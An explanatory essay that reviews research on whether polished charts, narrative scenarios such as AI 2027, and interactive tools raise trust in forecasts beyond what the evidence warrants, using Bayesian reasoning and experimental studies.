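# Do polished visualizations and narrative scenarios make forecasts more believable than warranted?

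## What does it mean to believe a forecast more than it deserves?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about artificial intelligence, on a website built for it. Its dated chapters run from clumsy software agents in mid-2025 to superhuman machines and two alternative endings. Suppose a reader thought there was a 25% chance of superhuman AI before 2030 when they opened the site, and a 50% chance when they closed it.

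Part of that rise may be warranted, since the site has arguments and numbers that may be new to her. Part may come from the charts, the typography and the well-told story. A *presentation effect* is a change in belief, trust or action that comes from how someone presents a forecast, while its content and evidence stay the same. One possible cause is *visual polish*, meaning design quality that adds no information about the forecast. Judging whether such an effect leaves people believing too much is harder than detecting the effect, because it also requires estimating how much belief the forecast deserved.

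### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. A *projection* is a claim about what follows if certain assumptions hold, with no claim that they will. A *scenario* is a description of one possible course of events, with or without a probability.

Readers can easily mistake a conditional projection for an unconditional forecast, and the error can be large. For example, a projection might give some AI milestone an 80% chance by 2030 if spending on computing keeps doubling every year. A reader who overlooks the condition will believe the milestone has an 80% chance. But if that reader thinks the doubling has a 30% chance of continuing, and would give the milestone a 10% chance otherwise, they should put it at 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 31%.

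The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has tried to standardize the vocabulary. Under its *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely", and a scenario is "not a forecast". Even specialists don't reliably follow these definitions. Bray (2013), in *“Prediction” or “Projection”?*, reports two surveys of climate scientists in which about 29% (in 2008) and 28% (in 2013) used "projection" for probable developments, contrary to the IPCC's usage. The climate scientist Roger Pielke Sr. replied to Bray that a projection is just a "what if" prediction. That seems logically right to me, but the reader still needs to know how likely the "what if" is.

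The authors call *AI 2027* a scenario and "one of many possible futures", but also their "best guess", with predictive accuracy as the goal. One of them, Eli Lifland, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, which is a weaker standard than being probable. Several newspapers nonetheless implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, a reading the AI Futures Project rejected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

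### Trust, probability and action

"More convinced" can mean that a reader rates a chart as more trustworthy, states a higher probability, or acts differently. Researchers measure all three, and the results may not agree. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (Elhamdadi, Gaba and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people rated maps for trustworthiness and also picked one to guide a fire engine in an emergency. They did not always pick the maps with high ratings. Ratings can also depend on how a questionnaire is presented, as one popular twelve-item trust scale produces higher scores when the favourable items come first.

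UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports a randomized survey from March 2024 in which different groups read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the 2026 date were not significantly more alarmed than those given later dates. We can't tell from alarm alone whether they disbelieved the date or believed it and stayed calm.

*Vistrust* (Elhamdadi, Stefkovics and colleagues, 2023) separates trust in a visualization (whether it is clear, usable and faithful to the numbers) from trust in the data beneath it (whether they are accurate, complete and up to date). Most studies measure trust with a single question, roughly "how much do you trust this visualization?", which combines the two. The difference matters for forecasts because the "data" are often a model's output, and a chart can accurately plot the output of a bad model.

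Some design advice overlooks whether trust is deserved. In *Trustworthy by Design*, McKinley, Pandey and Ottley (2025) asked 40 people to rank charts and explain their rankings. Based on the responses, they advise designers to put effort into aesthetics because attractive charts raise trust. They adopt a definition of trustworthiness as whatever properties of a visualization lead users to trust it, so an attractive chart of invented numbers could count as trustworthy. A better target is *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with the reliability of the thing trusted.

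### When is a rise too much?

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at Harvard that advanced AI could cause human extinction, then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 attendees gave before and after. Their mean estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, though partly because the answers came in seven wide bins. Confidence also rose, as did agreement that the risk should be a global priority.

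The figures don't show whether the event made people believe too much, because there was no control group that read the same arguments on paper and nobody knows the right answer. The fifteen people who knew only a little about the subject moved up by 12 points on average, while the ten self-described experts moved down by 4 because two of them changed their answers. The less informed group may have had the most to learn or been the easiest to sway, and the numbers fit either explanation.

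To show over-belief, researchers need to present the same content in two ways, randomly assign who sees which, and compare people's beliefs with a benchmark for how much belief the content supports. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) base this benchmark on an ideal reader who sees the same display as the human participants and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

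In their example, someone must decide whether to salt a car park. The expected overnight low is always 5°C, but the standard deviation is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, so the chance of frost is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%. The ideal reader learns nothing from a picture of the mean alone, so her estimate stays at the average of the four, about 8%. An error bar, a shaded gradient and an animation each show the spread, so she reaches the same probability from any of them.

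Now take a night with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, when the right answer is 4.78%, and some made-up human responses:

- People who see a plain error bar say 5% and people who see a handsome animation say 15%. Presentation has produced over-belief.
- The plain group says 1% and the handsome group says 5%. The presentation effect is real, and it has cured an under-reaction.
- Both groups say 15%. There is plenty of over-belief and no presentation effect.

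A mistaken belief may or may not change what someone does. In the car park example, salting needlessly loses 10 points and leaving a frost unsalted loses 100, so salting is the better choice once the chance of frost passes about 9%. Someone who wrongly puts the chance at 8% on that night doesn't salt, and neither does someone who has the right figure.

Experimenters have run versions of this comparison with people. In *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement*, Karduni, Markant and colleagues (2020) had participants draw their belief about a relationship, such as the one between the weight and price of diamonds, as a line with a cone of plausible alternatives around it. Participants then saw a scatterplot, with or without a display of uncertainty, and drew their belief again. The researchers compared the change with a Bayesian model. Participants changed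 their beliefs less when the plot conflicted with what they already thought.

*A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* (2019) found that people on average updated their beliefs in a roughly rational way, though individuals often didn't. *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data* (2020), which had 4,800 participants, found that people tended to deviate more from rational updating when the dataset was large. According to Karduni and colleagues, participants in the 2019 study also stayed more uncertain than they should have been under the Bayesian model. So people may usually update too little on good evidence, and a persuasive display could sometimes bring them closer to the right answer.

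Nobody has an equivalent of the frost table for superhuman AI, but a randomized study can still be useful. If two groups start with the same beliefs and see the same content, differing only in the design they were randomly assigned, then a gap between their answers means that at least one group believes the forecast too much or too little. Deciding which one requires a judgement about the evidence, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about that too.

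### Being right and having good reason

*Warranted belief* is the degree of belief that the evidence available at the time supports, so later events don't settle whether someone believed a forecast too much. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade ahead of what forecasters had predicted in 2021. Someone who expected that win within five years because a film had impressed him believed the forecast more than he had reason to, even though it came true. A forecaster who studied the record and put the date in the late 2030s may still have had good reason to doubt an earlier one.

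A single outcome is some evidence about a forecaster's method. If one forecaster gave the win a 60% chance and another gave it 10%, the win favours the first one's method by six to one. But one outcome can't establish *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Establishing that requires many forecasts, and the arrival of superhuman AI is one event.

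### Polish as an observation

Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. It matters which claim. Kestin and Soares report a ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the rise in their audience's estimates, but the claim it supports is that the audience really tended to move upward. It has no bearing on whether AI is that dangerous.

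The reader who went from 25% to 50% multiplied her odds by 3. Strong new arguments could justify that. But suppose she already knew every argument on the site, and only the polish was new to her. Polish is at most indirect evidence about the future of AI. Careful forecasters may be somewhat more likely to produce polished sites, and they are right more often. If 60% of careful forecasters and 50% of careless ones publish with this much polish, the likelihood ratio for care is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. If she started at even odds that the forecasters were careful, she should now be at 1.2 to 1, or about 55%. If she reacts as though the ratio were 3, she will be at 75%.

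Her belief about AI also depends on how often claims of this sort come true. If they come true 40% of the time when the authors are careful and 10% when they are careless, and she thinks the authors are equally likely to be either, she should give the claim a 25% chance of coming true.

| How she treats the polish | Authors were careful | Superhuman AI before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 50% | 25% |
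| Ratio of 1.2 for care (warranted) | 54.5% | 26.4% |
| Ratio of 3 for care | 75% | 32.5% |
| Ratio of 3 applied directly to the event | – | 50% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A ratio of 1.2 for care shrinks to about 1.07 for the event because care is only loosely related to being right. Overrating the authors' care puts her off by about 6 points, while letting the design count directly in favour of the event puts her off by nearly 24.

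### When is polish real evidence?

The 1.2 was a guess, and the true value could be higher. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that an act that takes effort or money can reveal quality when good candidates find it easier than bad ones do. If making a clear chart takes a firm grasp of the data, a clear chart is some evidence of that grasp. A careful layout is also some evidence of a careful model if people who work hard on one also work hard on the other.

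Polish stops being good evidence of effort when tools make it easy to produce, as has already happened in the online job market. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, employers valued a well-tailored proposal (one standard deviation above average) as much as a $26 cut in the asking wage, on bids between $30 and $250. This made sense because tailoring predicted effort, and effort predicted finishing the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after the platform launched an AI writing tool. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who tailored their own letters got less credit for it.

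The mechanism seen with cover letters should also apply to forecasts. If AI tools let 95% of careful forecasters and 90% of careless ones publish polished work, the ratio between those shares drops from 1.2 to about 1.06. Readers of forecasts are in one respect worse placed than employers. Employers learn within weeks whether a hire was any good, and in Cui and colleagues' data they adjusted within a month. Someone who reads a forecast for 2030 may wait years to learn whether it was any good.

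Polish can also reflect somebody else's skill. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, a separate organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, designed and built the *AI 2027* site, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text in an engaging style. The polish is decent evidence of their skill but weaker evidence of the quality of the forecasting. People who mainly want to persuade also have reasons to pay for good design. The AI critic Gary Marcus seems to have had something like this in mind when, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he remarked on the domain name and the "fancy graphs". If persuaders polish their work more than careful forecasters do, the likelihood ratio falls below 1 and polish should lower belief.

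The same *About Us* page has a better signal, an offer of $100 to anyone who finds an error. The offer costs authors more if they have made more mistakes.

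## Do better-looking charts win more trust?

Readers have some reason to trust a polished forecast more if careful forecasters produce more polished work than careless ones. Researchers have run experiments on how much polish affects people's trust, mostly using ordinary charts rather than forecasts.

The best-known studies are by the psychologists Chujun Lin and Mark Thornton, in *Fooled by beautiful data*. According to Notes on Persuasion's *Beautiful Graphs Increase Trust*, they gathered 310 graphs from scientific publications, 110 from news outlets and 439 from social media, then asked participants how beautiful each graph looked and how much they trusted it. The more beautiful people found a graph, the more they trusted it. The effects were large and held in all three collections, on subjects from sport to specialist science.

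That correlation could arise because the same people gave both ratings. Someone who found a graph clear, or liked its message, might have rated it higher on both. Psychologists call this the halo effect: one good quality improves our opinion of the rest. In their review of ways to measure trust, Elhamdadi and colleagues note that telling people about the halo effect doesn't reduce it. To test whether beauty itself affects trust, Lin and Thornton ran a fourth study in which they varied how beautiful and how misleading a graph was independently. Beauty raised trust, but misleadingness had no detectable effect.

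More beautiful graphs also led people to think their makers were more competent. Once the researchers accounted for this, beauty had no significant remaining effect on trust. Inferring competence from beauty can be as reasonable for a graph as for a polished website, and participants couldn't have known that the experimenters had broken the usual link between the two. So the effect of beauty doesn't prove that people overrate it. The result for misleadingness is harder to excuse, because the misleading features were visible to participants.

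The role of perceived competence is less certain than the effect of beauty on trust. Lin and Thornton varied beauty but measured perceived competence without varying it. A generally good impression could have raised both perceived competence and trust.

They also looked for signs that beauty matters outside experiments. More beautiful graphs had more comments on Reddit, and scientific papers with more beautiful graphs had more citations. They found no such pattern for news, where they had to rely on a third-party app's counts of shares, likes and comments. The Reddit and citation results are weak evidence about trust, because people also comment on things they distrust, and a well-funded laboratory may produce both better figures and better-cited research.

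### Colour, typefaces and cartoon bars

In Lin and Thornton's data, colour was the strongest predictor of whether people found a graph beautiful. They were more likely to if it used vivid colours, and less likely to if it used black, white and red. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues tested colour and other features one at a time.

In the first study, 148 people compared plain bar charts with decorated versions of the same data. Some decorated charts were cartoons, with hand-drawn bars and lettering in the style of the data journalist Mona Chalabi. Others were picture charts, which used pictures of real objects as bars. Participants rated the credibility of each chart's message on a seven-point scale. Plain charts averaged 5.04, picture charts 4.88 and cartoon charts 3.76. When participants had to pick the more credible of two charts, they strongly preferred plain charts to cartoons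 (odds ratio about 15) but had no clear preference between plain and picture charts. Their scores on a chart-reading test made no difference to their ratings.

In a second experiment, 160 people ranked six designs of the same chart by credibility, and did this for four topics. Some of the designs differed in only one respect, so the researchers could isolate its effect:

- Coloured bars ranked about one place above grey ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite.
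- An ordinary typeface ranked about 2.75 places above a hand-drawn one.
- Plain bars ranked about one place above cartoon bars.
- Plain bars also ranked above picture bars, on every topic but one.

Song and colleagues are inconsistent about the picture bars. They list them among the features that enhanced credibility in the abstract, but call plain and picture bars similarly credible in the discussion. The rankings they report clearly favour plain bars (p < 0.0001), as does the caption of their opening figure, so the abstract appears to be wrong.

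Participants seem to have trusted charts that looked professionally made in standard software more than charts that looked handmade. One said a plain chart seemed "more focused on the facts than the design". Song and colleagues suggest that people have learned from decades of software defaults to associate this look with science. If so, a plain chart's look also persuades, and removing decoration doesn't remove the effect of presentation.

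However, 22 of the 160 participants ranked plain charts as the least credible. In the first experiment, one participant trusted a picture chart because "someone was paid to make this aesthetically pleasing", taking its polish as a sign of effort. McKinley and colleagues also cite work by Pandey and colleagues in which people rated colourful, embellished charts higher on qualities such as clarity and credibility. They also found charts from news outlets more credible than charts from scientists or governments, even when they weren't told the source.

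Rankings don't show how much more people believed one chart than another. Someone who believed all six equally still had to put one last. In the first experiment, the researchers let about a quarter of participants answer "neither" when choosing between two charts. Among them, the preference for plain over cartoon charts was weaker but didn't disappear, so forcing the others to choose probably created some of their preference.

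### Simple and complicated charts

In *A Four-Stage Framework of Visual Complexity and Trust as Mediated by Effort* (2026), Lin, Guan and colleagues (a different Lin) varied how complicated a chart looked while keeping its data the same. They showed each of 759 people one of 24 charts. The simplest were black and white with little text, and the most elaborate had several colours, annotations and a linked world map. Participants rated the chart's complexity, answered questions about its content, and rated their trust in its design and in its data. They trusted the design slightly less when the chart was more complex, but complexity had no detectable relationship with trust in the data.

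The researchers measured "trust in design" by asking whether the chart was easy to understand and whether it was difficult to use, so the finding shows little more than that complicated charts are harder to read. It gives little reassurance that readers judge a chart's numbers separately from its design. Complexity also explained only about 1% of the variation in trust in the design when the researchers fitted a straight line, and about 2% when they fitted a more flexible curve.

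Lin and colleagues divide the curve into four stages, in which extra complexity first distracts readers, then engages them, then overwhelms them and finally makes them give up. Trust in the design rises again in the final stage. The researchers suggest that people may take a baffling chart for expert work and blame themselves for not following it. Such over-belief would be worrying and is plausible, but the evidence for it here is thin because the final stage covers average complexity ratings from 50 to 55 out of 100, at the edge of the data, where a fitted curve is least reliable.

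Elhamdadi and colleagues got a different result in *Vistrust*, an experiment with 543 people. People who saw more complex charts trusted both the chart and its data less. They thought the data were more biased and rated the source as less clearly displayed, although every version displayed it equally clearly. The most likely reason for the conflict is that the most complex charts in *Vistrust* showed six categories of data and the simplest showed two, so the effect wasn't purely due to presentation.

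*Vistrust* also found that people's general trust in science predicted their trust in a chart better than anything about the chart itself did. The topic mattered too, as people found the same numbers more trustworthy when Elhamdadi and colleagues labelled them as Covid cases rather than as crop diseases in Croatia.

People who liked a chart, or thought it looked scientific, tended to trust it more. Once the researchers accounted for those opinions, how pretty people found the chart didn't help predict their trust. This is compatible with Lin and Thornton's results if beauty increases trust by making people like a chart or think well of its maker.

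### Processing fluency

One proposed explanation for why a chart's looks might affect trust is *processing fluency*, the ease with which someone takes in information. According to this explanation, people mistake that ease for a merit of the chart itself, so a chart that is easy to read also seems more attractive and more reliable.

Much of the evidence comes from outside data visualization. Elhamdadi and colleagues cite a study in which newly listed shares with easily pronounced names briefly outperformed shares with awkward names. They also cite a study in which people playing an investment game entrusted more money to partners with pronounceable usernames. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that people are more likely to judge a statement true when it appears in a highly visible colour.

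Elhamdadi, Padilla and Xiong (2022), in *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations*, tested whether people place more trust in charts that are easier to read. They made scatterplots harder to read by blurring the points, fading them, outlining them, adding heavy gridlines, stretching the scale or making the points overlap. They asked 624 people to imagine selling tickets to an event through two companies, one that presented its strategy with a clear chart and one that used a degraded chart. On average, people gave 51.8% of their tickets to the company with the clear chart and rated it slightly more trustworthy, at 3.89 against 3.68 on a seven-point scale.

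The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The researchers report a p-value of 0.004 for the tickets. Their test treats the two companies' ticket shares as independent observations, even though each participant's shares must add up to 100%. If each participant counts once, the p-value is about 0.04.

It's also not clear that fluency was responsible. In a separate experiment with 612 people, the researchers checked whether the degraded charts were harder to process. Participants read them somewhat less accurately, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they didn't report putting in more effort. The researchers also moved the points to make them overlap in one version, which changed the data as well as the design.

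Fluency doesn't always increase trust, either. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer has argued that people treat ease as informative only when they can't find another explanation for it. This might be why some polished charts backfire. Readers who think a chart is pleasant to read because it had a good designer may stop treating that pleasantness as a reason to trust its content.

### When a chart looks too designed

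In *Visualization Vibes*, Morgenstern, Fox and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 Tumblr users about charts, some of which had their text replaced to hide their topic. Participants readily guessed who had made each chart, what software they had used and what their politics were. One said that a chart so pretty that it must have involved a graphic designer and a marketing team was "trying to sell you something", while a chart with "Microsoft Office vibes" seemed more neutral to her. Others took bad design as a sign of good intentions, reasoning that someone so bad at design was unlikely to be manipulating them.

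The researchers chose Tumblr users for their shared culture, not to represent the public. But some of McKinley and colleagues' 40 participants, recruited on a general survey platform, were also suspicious and saw infographics as attempts to influence their opinions. Each person in that study tended to give the same reasons for trusting different charts, but those reasons conflicted between people. The average effect of polish on trust could therefore hide a group of readers who trust polished charts less.

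In a follow-up survey, *Quantifying Visualization Vibes*, Fox, Morgenstern and colleagues (2025) asked 318 people (78 Tumblr users and 240 other American adults) to rate charts with the text obscured. Beauty alone accounted for 12% of the variation in how much people trusted a chart's maker. Adding impressions of whether the maker was skilled with data, shared the participant's values, and wanted to inform or to persuade raised the figure to 51%. Perceived intent was much more strongly related to trust than beauty was.

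Beauty also mattered less when the maker seemed to want to inform. A chart that seemed intended to persuade depended more on its looks.

This can be consistent with the interviews, even though good design most helps the makers whom people suspect of selling something, because the statistical model compares charts whose makers seem to have the same intent. If a lavish chart makes a reader suspect a sales pitch and trust it less, the model attributes the lost trust to the maker's perceived intent rather than to the chart's beauty. Suspicion can't have been the usual reaction, because people generally trusted more beautiful charts more. To find out how common it was, researchers would have to vary the beauty of the same chart, but Fox and colleagues only asked people to rate how beautiful charts were.

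Professionals are wary of some ways of improving an image's looks. Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?*, asked 95 visualization researchers, practitioners and scientists to rate how acceptable various changes to 3D scientific images were. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave 3.38 to moving the camera and 3.27 to smoothing, but only 1.61 to adding a feature and 1.40 to changing a shape. They seem to have cared more about whether a change would alter how people interpret the image than about whether it altered the data, since smoothing alters the data and still rated almost as high as moving the camera.

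One of the experts warned that natural-looking depictions of extreme events imply "details that are not known". Pictures of the future carry the same risk, because an artist who draws a realistic scene must add details that no forecaster predicted. The experts also found every change less acceptable when the survey attributed it to AI, even though the images were identical. The survey collected opinions about what designers should do and didn't test what the images lead readers to believe.

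### "Trust junk"

A presentation can also look thorough because it contains a lot of information. Wall and colleagues coined the term *trust junk* for visualizations that raise trust in an AI system but have no meaningful connection to how it works or to its data. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether such material raises trust when all of it is accurate.

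They built a deliberately bad model for predicting whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that Black men will fail and that everyone else will pass. The model is right 93.7% of the time because nearly all the candidates in the data passed, but it is less accurate than predicting that everyone passes, which would be right 94.8% of the time.

Eighty-three participants each looked at eight candidates, saw the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. The researchers randomly assigned the participants to one of three conditions, which differed in how much explanation came with the predictions.

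| Condition | What participants saw | People | Trust in the model | Agreement that it was fair across race (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The candidate's profile, the prediction, and basic facts about the model's origin | 28 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| Model | The same, plus accuracy statistics | 27 | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| Everything | All of that, plus histograms of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates | 28 | 25.3 | 4.8 |

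The extra material was correct but misleading. An accuracy of 93.7% sounds impressive to someone who doesn't know the pass rate. Histograms of grades and test scores suggest that the model uses them, but it uses only race and gender. For the similar candidates, the researchers showed the real exam results and left out the predictions, which hid the fact that the model would have failed every Black man among them.

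People in the Everything condition agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two conditions, a difference of about one candidate in eight. Agreeing with the model also accounted for 89.3% of their mistakes, compared with 75.3% for the others. Twelve of the 28 people in the Baseline condition mentioned problems with race or gender in their written answers, a larger share than in either of the other conditions. Nobody in any condition fully worked out the rule.

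This experiment comes closer than the others to showing over-belief because the researchers had a benchmark: they knew exactly how bad the model's predictions were. Everyone saw predictions from the same model, but people relied on it more when they had more irrelevant facts about it. The experiment measured both their decisions and their stated trust.

The experiment had fewer than 30 people in each condition, so the true size of the effect could be quite different. The conditions also didn't differ significantly on whether the model was biased by gender, biased overall or ethical. Correll and colleagues varied the amount of information and left aesthetic appeal for future work. The equivalent in forecasting would be a long technical appendix whose presence may reassure readers even though its contents, while all true, have no bearing on whether the forecast is any good.

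### From trust to belief

Researchers have found again and again that design affects ratings of trust. They have much less evidence that it affects what people believe.

The best-known experiment on belief hasn't held up well. In *Blinded with science*, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink had people read about a new drug and gave some of them a simple chart that only repeated figures from the text. Of those who saw the chart, 97% believed the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% of those who saw only the text. Tal and Wansink concluded that charts persuade by looking scientific.

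Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen doubted this, since a chart might simply help people understand how well a drug works. *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018) reports their four replications, with 623 participants in total. Adding the chart made the text no more persuasive, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to help people understand the drug's effect, though probably only very slightly.

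Dragicevic and Jansen's result counts against assuming that when people find a chart trustworthy, they believe the claim because of the chart. It doesn't refute Lin and Thornton, because Dragicevic and Jansen compared a chart with no chart, while Lin and Thornton compared more beautiful graphs with less beautiful ones.

Beliefs may also be harder to change than ratings. In *When do data visualizations persuade?* (2023), people with strong attitudes on a topic changed their beliefs less when a scatterplot conflicted with what they thought, and less still when it displayed uncertainty. Seeing several sets of data on the same topic did little to change their broader attitudes. The researchers didn't vary how attractive the scatterplots were, so it's unclear whether better-looking ones would have changed beliefs more.

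The two kinds of evidence would be easier to connect if researchers collected both from the same people. In their 2022 review, Elhamdadi and colleagues propose measuring trust by changes in belief. If someone sees a chart of infections falling after a vaccination campaign, she presumably trusts the chart if she becomes more confident in the vaccine and distrusts it if she becomes less confident. They point out that nobody had yet tested whether the designs that help people update their beliefs sensibly are also the ones they find trustworthy. None of the rating studies shows how to convert a point on a trust scale into a change in probability.

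Apart from studies of epidemic forecasts, few experiments have tested whether better-looking charts make forecasts more trusted. Most of the experiments above used existing data, such as Covid cases, Olympic medals and penguin weights, which a sceptical reader could in principle look up. Readers can't check a forecast that way, so they may rely more on their impression of whoever made the chart. If beauty works mainly by making the chart's maker seem competent, as Lin and Thornton's results suggest, it could matter more for forecasts than for ordinary charts. But people also know that the future is uncertain and may doubt any chart of it, in which case beauty could matter less.

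## Does interactivity make a forecast more convincing or better understood?

Many forecasts now have *interactivity*, meaning features that let a reader change what a display shows, such as sliders, filters or choices between branches. A reader can raise a growth rate, watch the predicted date move, and feel that she has tested the forecast herself, even though she can't yet check it against what happens.

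Interactive tools may make people more confident without improving their decisions. In the 1970s the psychologist Ellen Langer found that people expected more success in games of chance when they took a more active part, which she called the *illusion of control*. *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* (Davis, Kotteman and colleagues, 1996) applied the idea to software that lets managers enter decisions and assumptions into a business model and see the predicted results. In earlier experiments on production scheduling, people who used such software made no better decisions than those without it, but they believed it had helped. Davis and colleagues proposed two explanations for this belief. Entering scenarios might create a sense of control, or seeing many simulated outcomes might make success easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely.

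The opposite prediction is that interactivity informs people. If a reader changes the growth rate slightly and the predicted date moves by ten years, she learns that the forecast depends heavily on a number nobody knows, and she should trust the forecast less. In *Can Data Visualizations Change Minds?*, Markant, Rogha and colleagues draw on a theory that people change their attitudes more durably when they think through a message than when they rely on cues such as the source's reputation. One way to get people thinking is to have them guess the data first, as The New York Times has done with charts on which readers draw a trend before seeing the real one.

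Asking readers to guess before showing them the answer works less well for forecasts, because the actual outcome isn't known yet. A reader who draws her own curve for 2030 and then sees the forecaster's can tell that they differ, but she can't yet check which is wrong.

Interactivity could help a reader understand a forecast better and also lead them to trust it too much. To find out, researchers need to measure trust and accuracy together, but most studies of interactive charts have measured only one of them.

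### Interactive charts

Li, Brossard and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating data*, showed 517 students charts projecting the costs or waste volumes of three ways of managing nuclear fuel to 2100. Some students saw static charts, while others could hover over a curve to get exact figures or drag a slider to choose a year. The researchers expected the interactive charts to seem more credible, partly because people often mistake precision for accuracy.

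The researchers found a slight effect in the other direction, about 0.08 points on a five-point scale. It was barely significant (p = 0.046), and only after they adjusted for several factors, including how well students understood the chart and how well designed they thought it was. Interactivity could have changed both. Without the adjustments, the difference was smaller and not significant. The safest reading is that interactivity made little difference to credibility.

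The logo on the chart mattered more. Students found the data more credible when the chart carried the logo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) than when it carried the US Department of Energy's. The difference came from students who already trusted university scientists more than government agencies. Students also rated the data as more credible when they thought the chart was clear and well organized. Once Li and colleagues accounted for that impression, students who answered more questions about the chart correctly didn't find the data any more credible.

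The students could look up values but couldn't change any assumptions, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people feel they have checked a model.

*Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations* (Hu, Endert and Xiong, 2026) reports a different result with humidity forecasts for two cities. Some participants could control how much of the uncertainty they saw, while others saw a fixed display with the same information. People trusted the charts and their data more when the interactive features were "well designed" than when the display was static. They also predicted a humidity difference between the cities that was about 5.8 points larger, though they were not significantly more confident.

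Since the information was the same, the presentation itself affected both trust and belief. This isn't necessarily over-belief, because the abstract of Hu and colleagues' conference poster reports that predictions changed but not whether they became more accurate. And if the benefit is limited to "well designed" interactive features, it isn't a benefit of interactivity in general.

News stories often illustrate an issue with one person's case, and readers tend to remember the case and neglect the overall figures. *Vivid and Engaging* (2024) found that interactive charts led people to process those figures more carefully than text or static charts did, and that more careful processing was associated with more accurate perceptions of climate change and same-sex marriage. This supports the prediction that interactivity informs readers. But the charts presented existing data, and processing a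 forecast more carefully doesn't make the forecast itself more accurate.

### Simulated investing

Experiments on investment tools come closer to measuring over-belief, because the experimenters can set the true probabilities. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, asked people to divide money between a risky fund and a risk-free one. Different groups learned about the risky fund in different ways:

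- a description in numbers
- a graph of its possible returns
- *experience sampling*, in which they drew simulated returns one at a time
- a "risk tool" that combined these formats.

People who used experience sampling or the risk tool put more money into the risky fund. Those with the risk tool also saw the fund as less risky, had more confidence in it and estimated a lower chance of losing money.

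The researchers knew the fund's return distribution, so they could check participants' beliefs against it. People who used the risk tool recalled the fund's expected return and chance of loss more accurately than the others did. Their estimates of the chance of loss were lower and closer to the truth, so the other groups must generally have been too pessimistic. The tool therefore gave people better-founded confidence rather than making them overconfident. Afterwards, they were no more dissatisfied with their returns than the other groups, and they were willing to take similar risks again.

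A possible flaw is that participants could stop sampling whenever they liked. On average they drew only about 15 returns before the tool displayed some more and filled in the whole distribution. Some may have taken more risk because they happened to draw no large losses.

*Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2015) reports a main experiment and several variations, with 535 students in total. The students first read a description of an index's yearly returns, which came from 20 years of the S&P 500, an American share index. They chose one of five products, ranging from a guaranteed return to the index itself. Every student then had to draw 130 simulated returns before choosing again. One of the two choices determined how much real money they received. In the main experiment, with 105 students, 35% switched to a riskier product and 16% to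 a safer one.

The students also estimated the probabilities of various returns, once after reading the description and again after their first 30 draws.

| Return over one year | True probability | Median estimate before sampling | Median estimate after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 23.3% | 35% | 25% |
| Loss of more than 10% | 16.7% | 20% | 15% |
| Loss of more than 20% | 9.4% | 10% | 5% |
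| Gain of more than 10% | 50.2% | 23% | 30% |
| Gain of more than 20% | 25.6% | 10% | 15% |

Most of the medians moved towards the truth. The exception is the chance of a loss of more than 20%, which the typical student estimated almost correctly before sampling and put at about half its true value afterwards. Individual errors on this question still shrank on average, from 8.6 to 6.0 percentage points. But 30 draws contain fewer than three such losses on average, and about one person in five would see one or none. A short simulation can therefore make a disaster seem too unlikely even when its model is exactly right. The students drew another 100 returns before making their second choice, which may have corrected the impression.

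In another variation, 80 students saw a detailed bar chart of the returns before making their first choice. Sampling still led more of them to increase their risk (37.5%) than to reduce it (11.3%), and it still improved their probability estimates, but it no longer made them feel better informed. When 48 other students sampled first and read the description afterwards, the description made them feel less informed and less confident. How informed people feel is therefore a poor measure of whether a tool has taught them anything.

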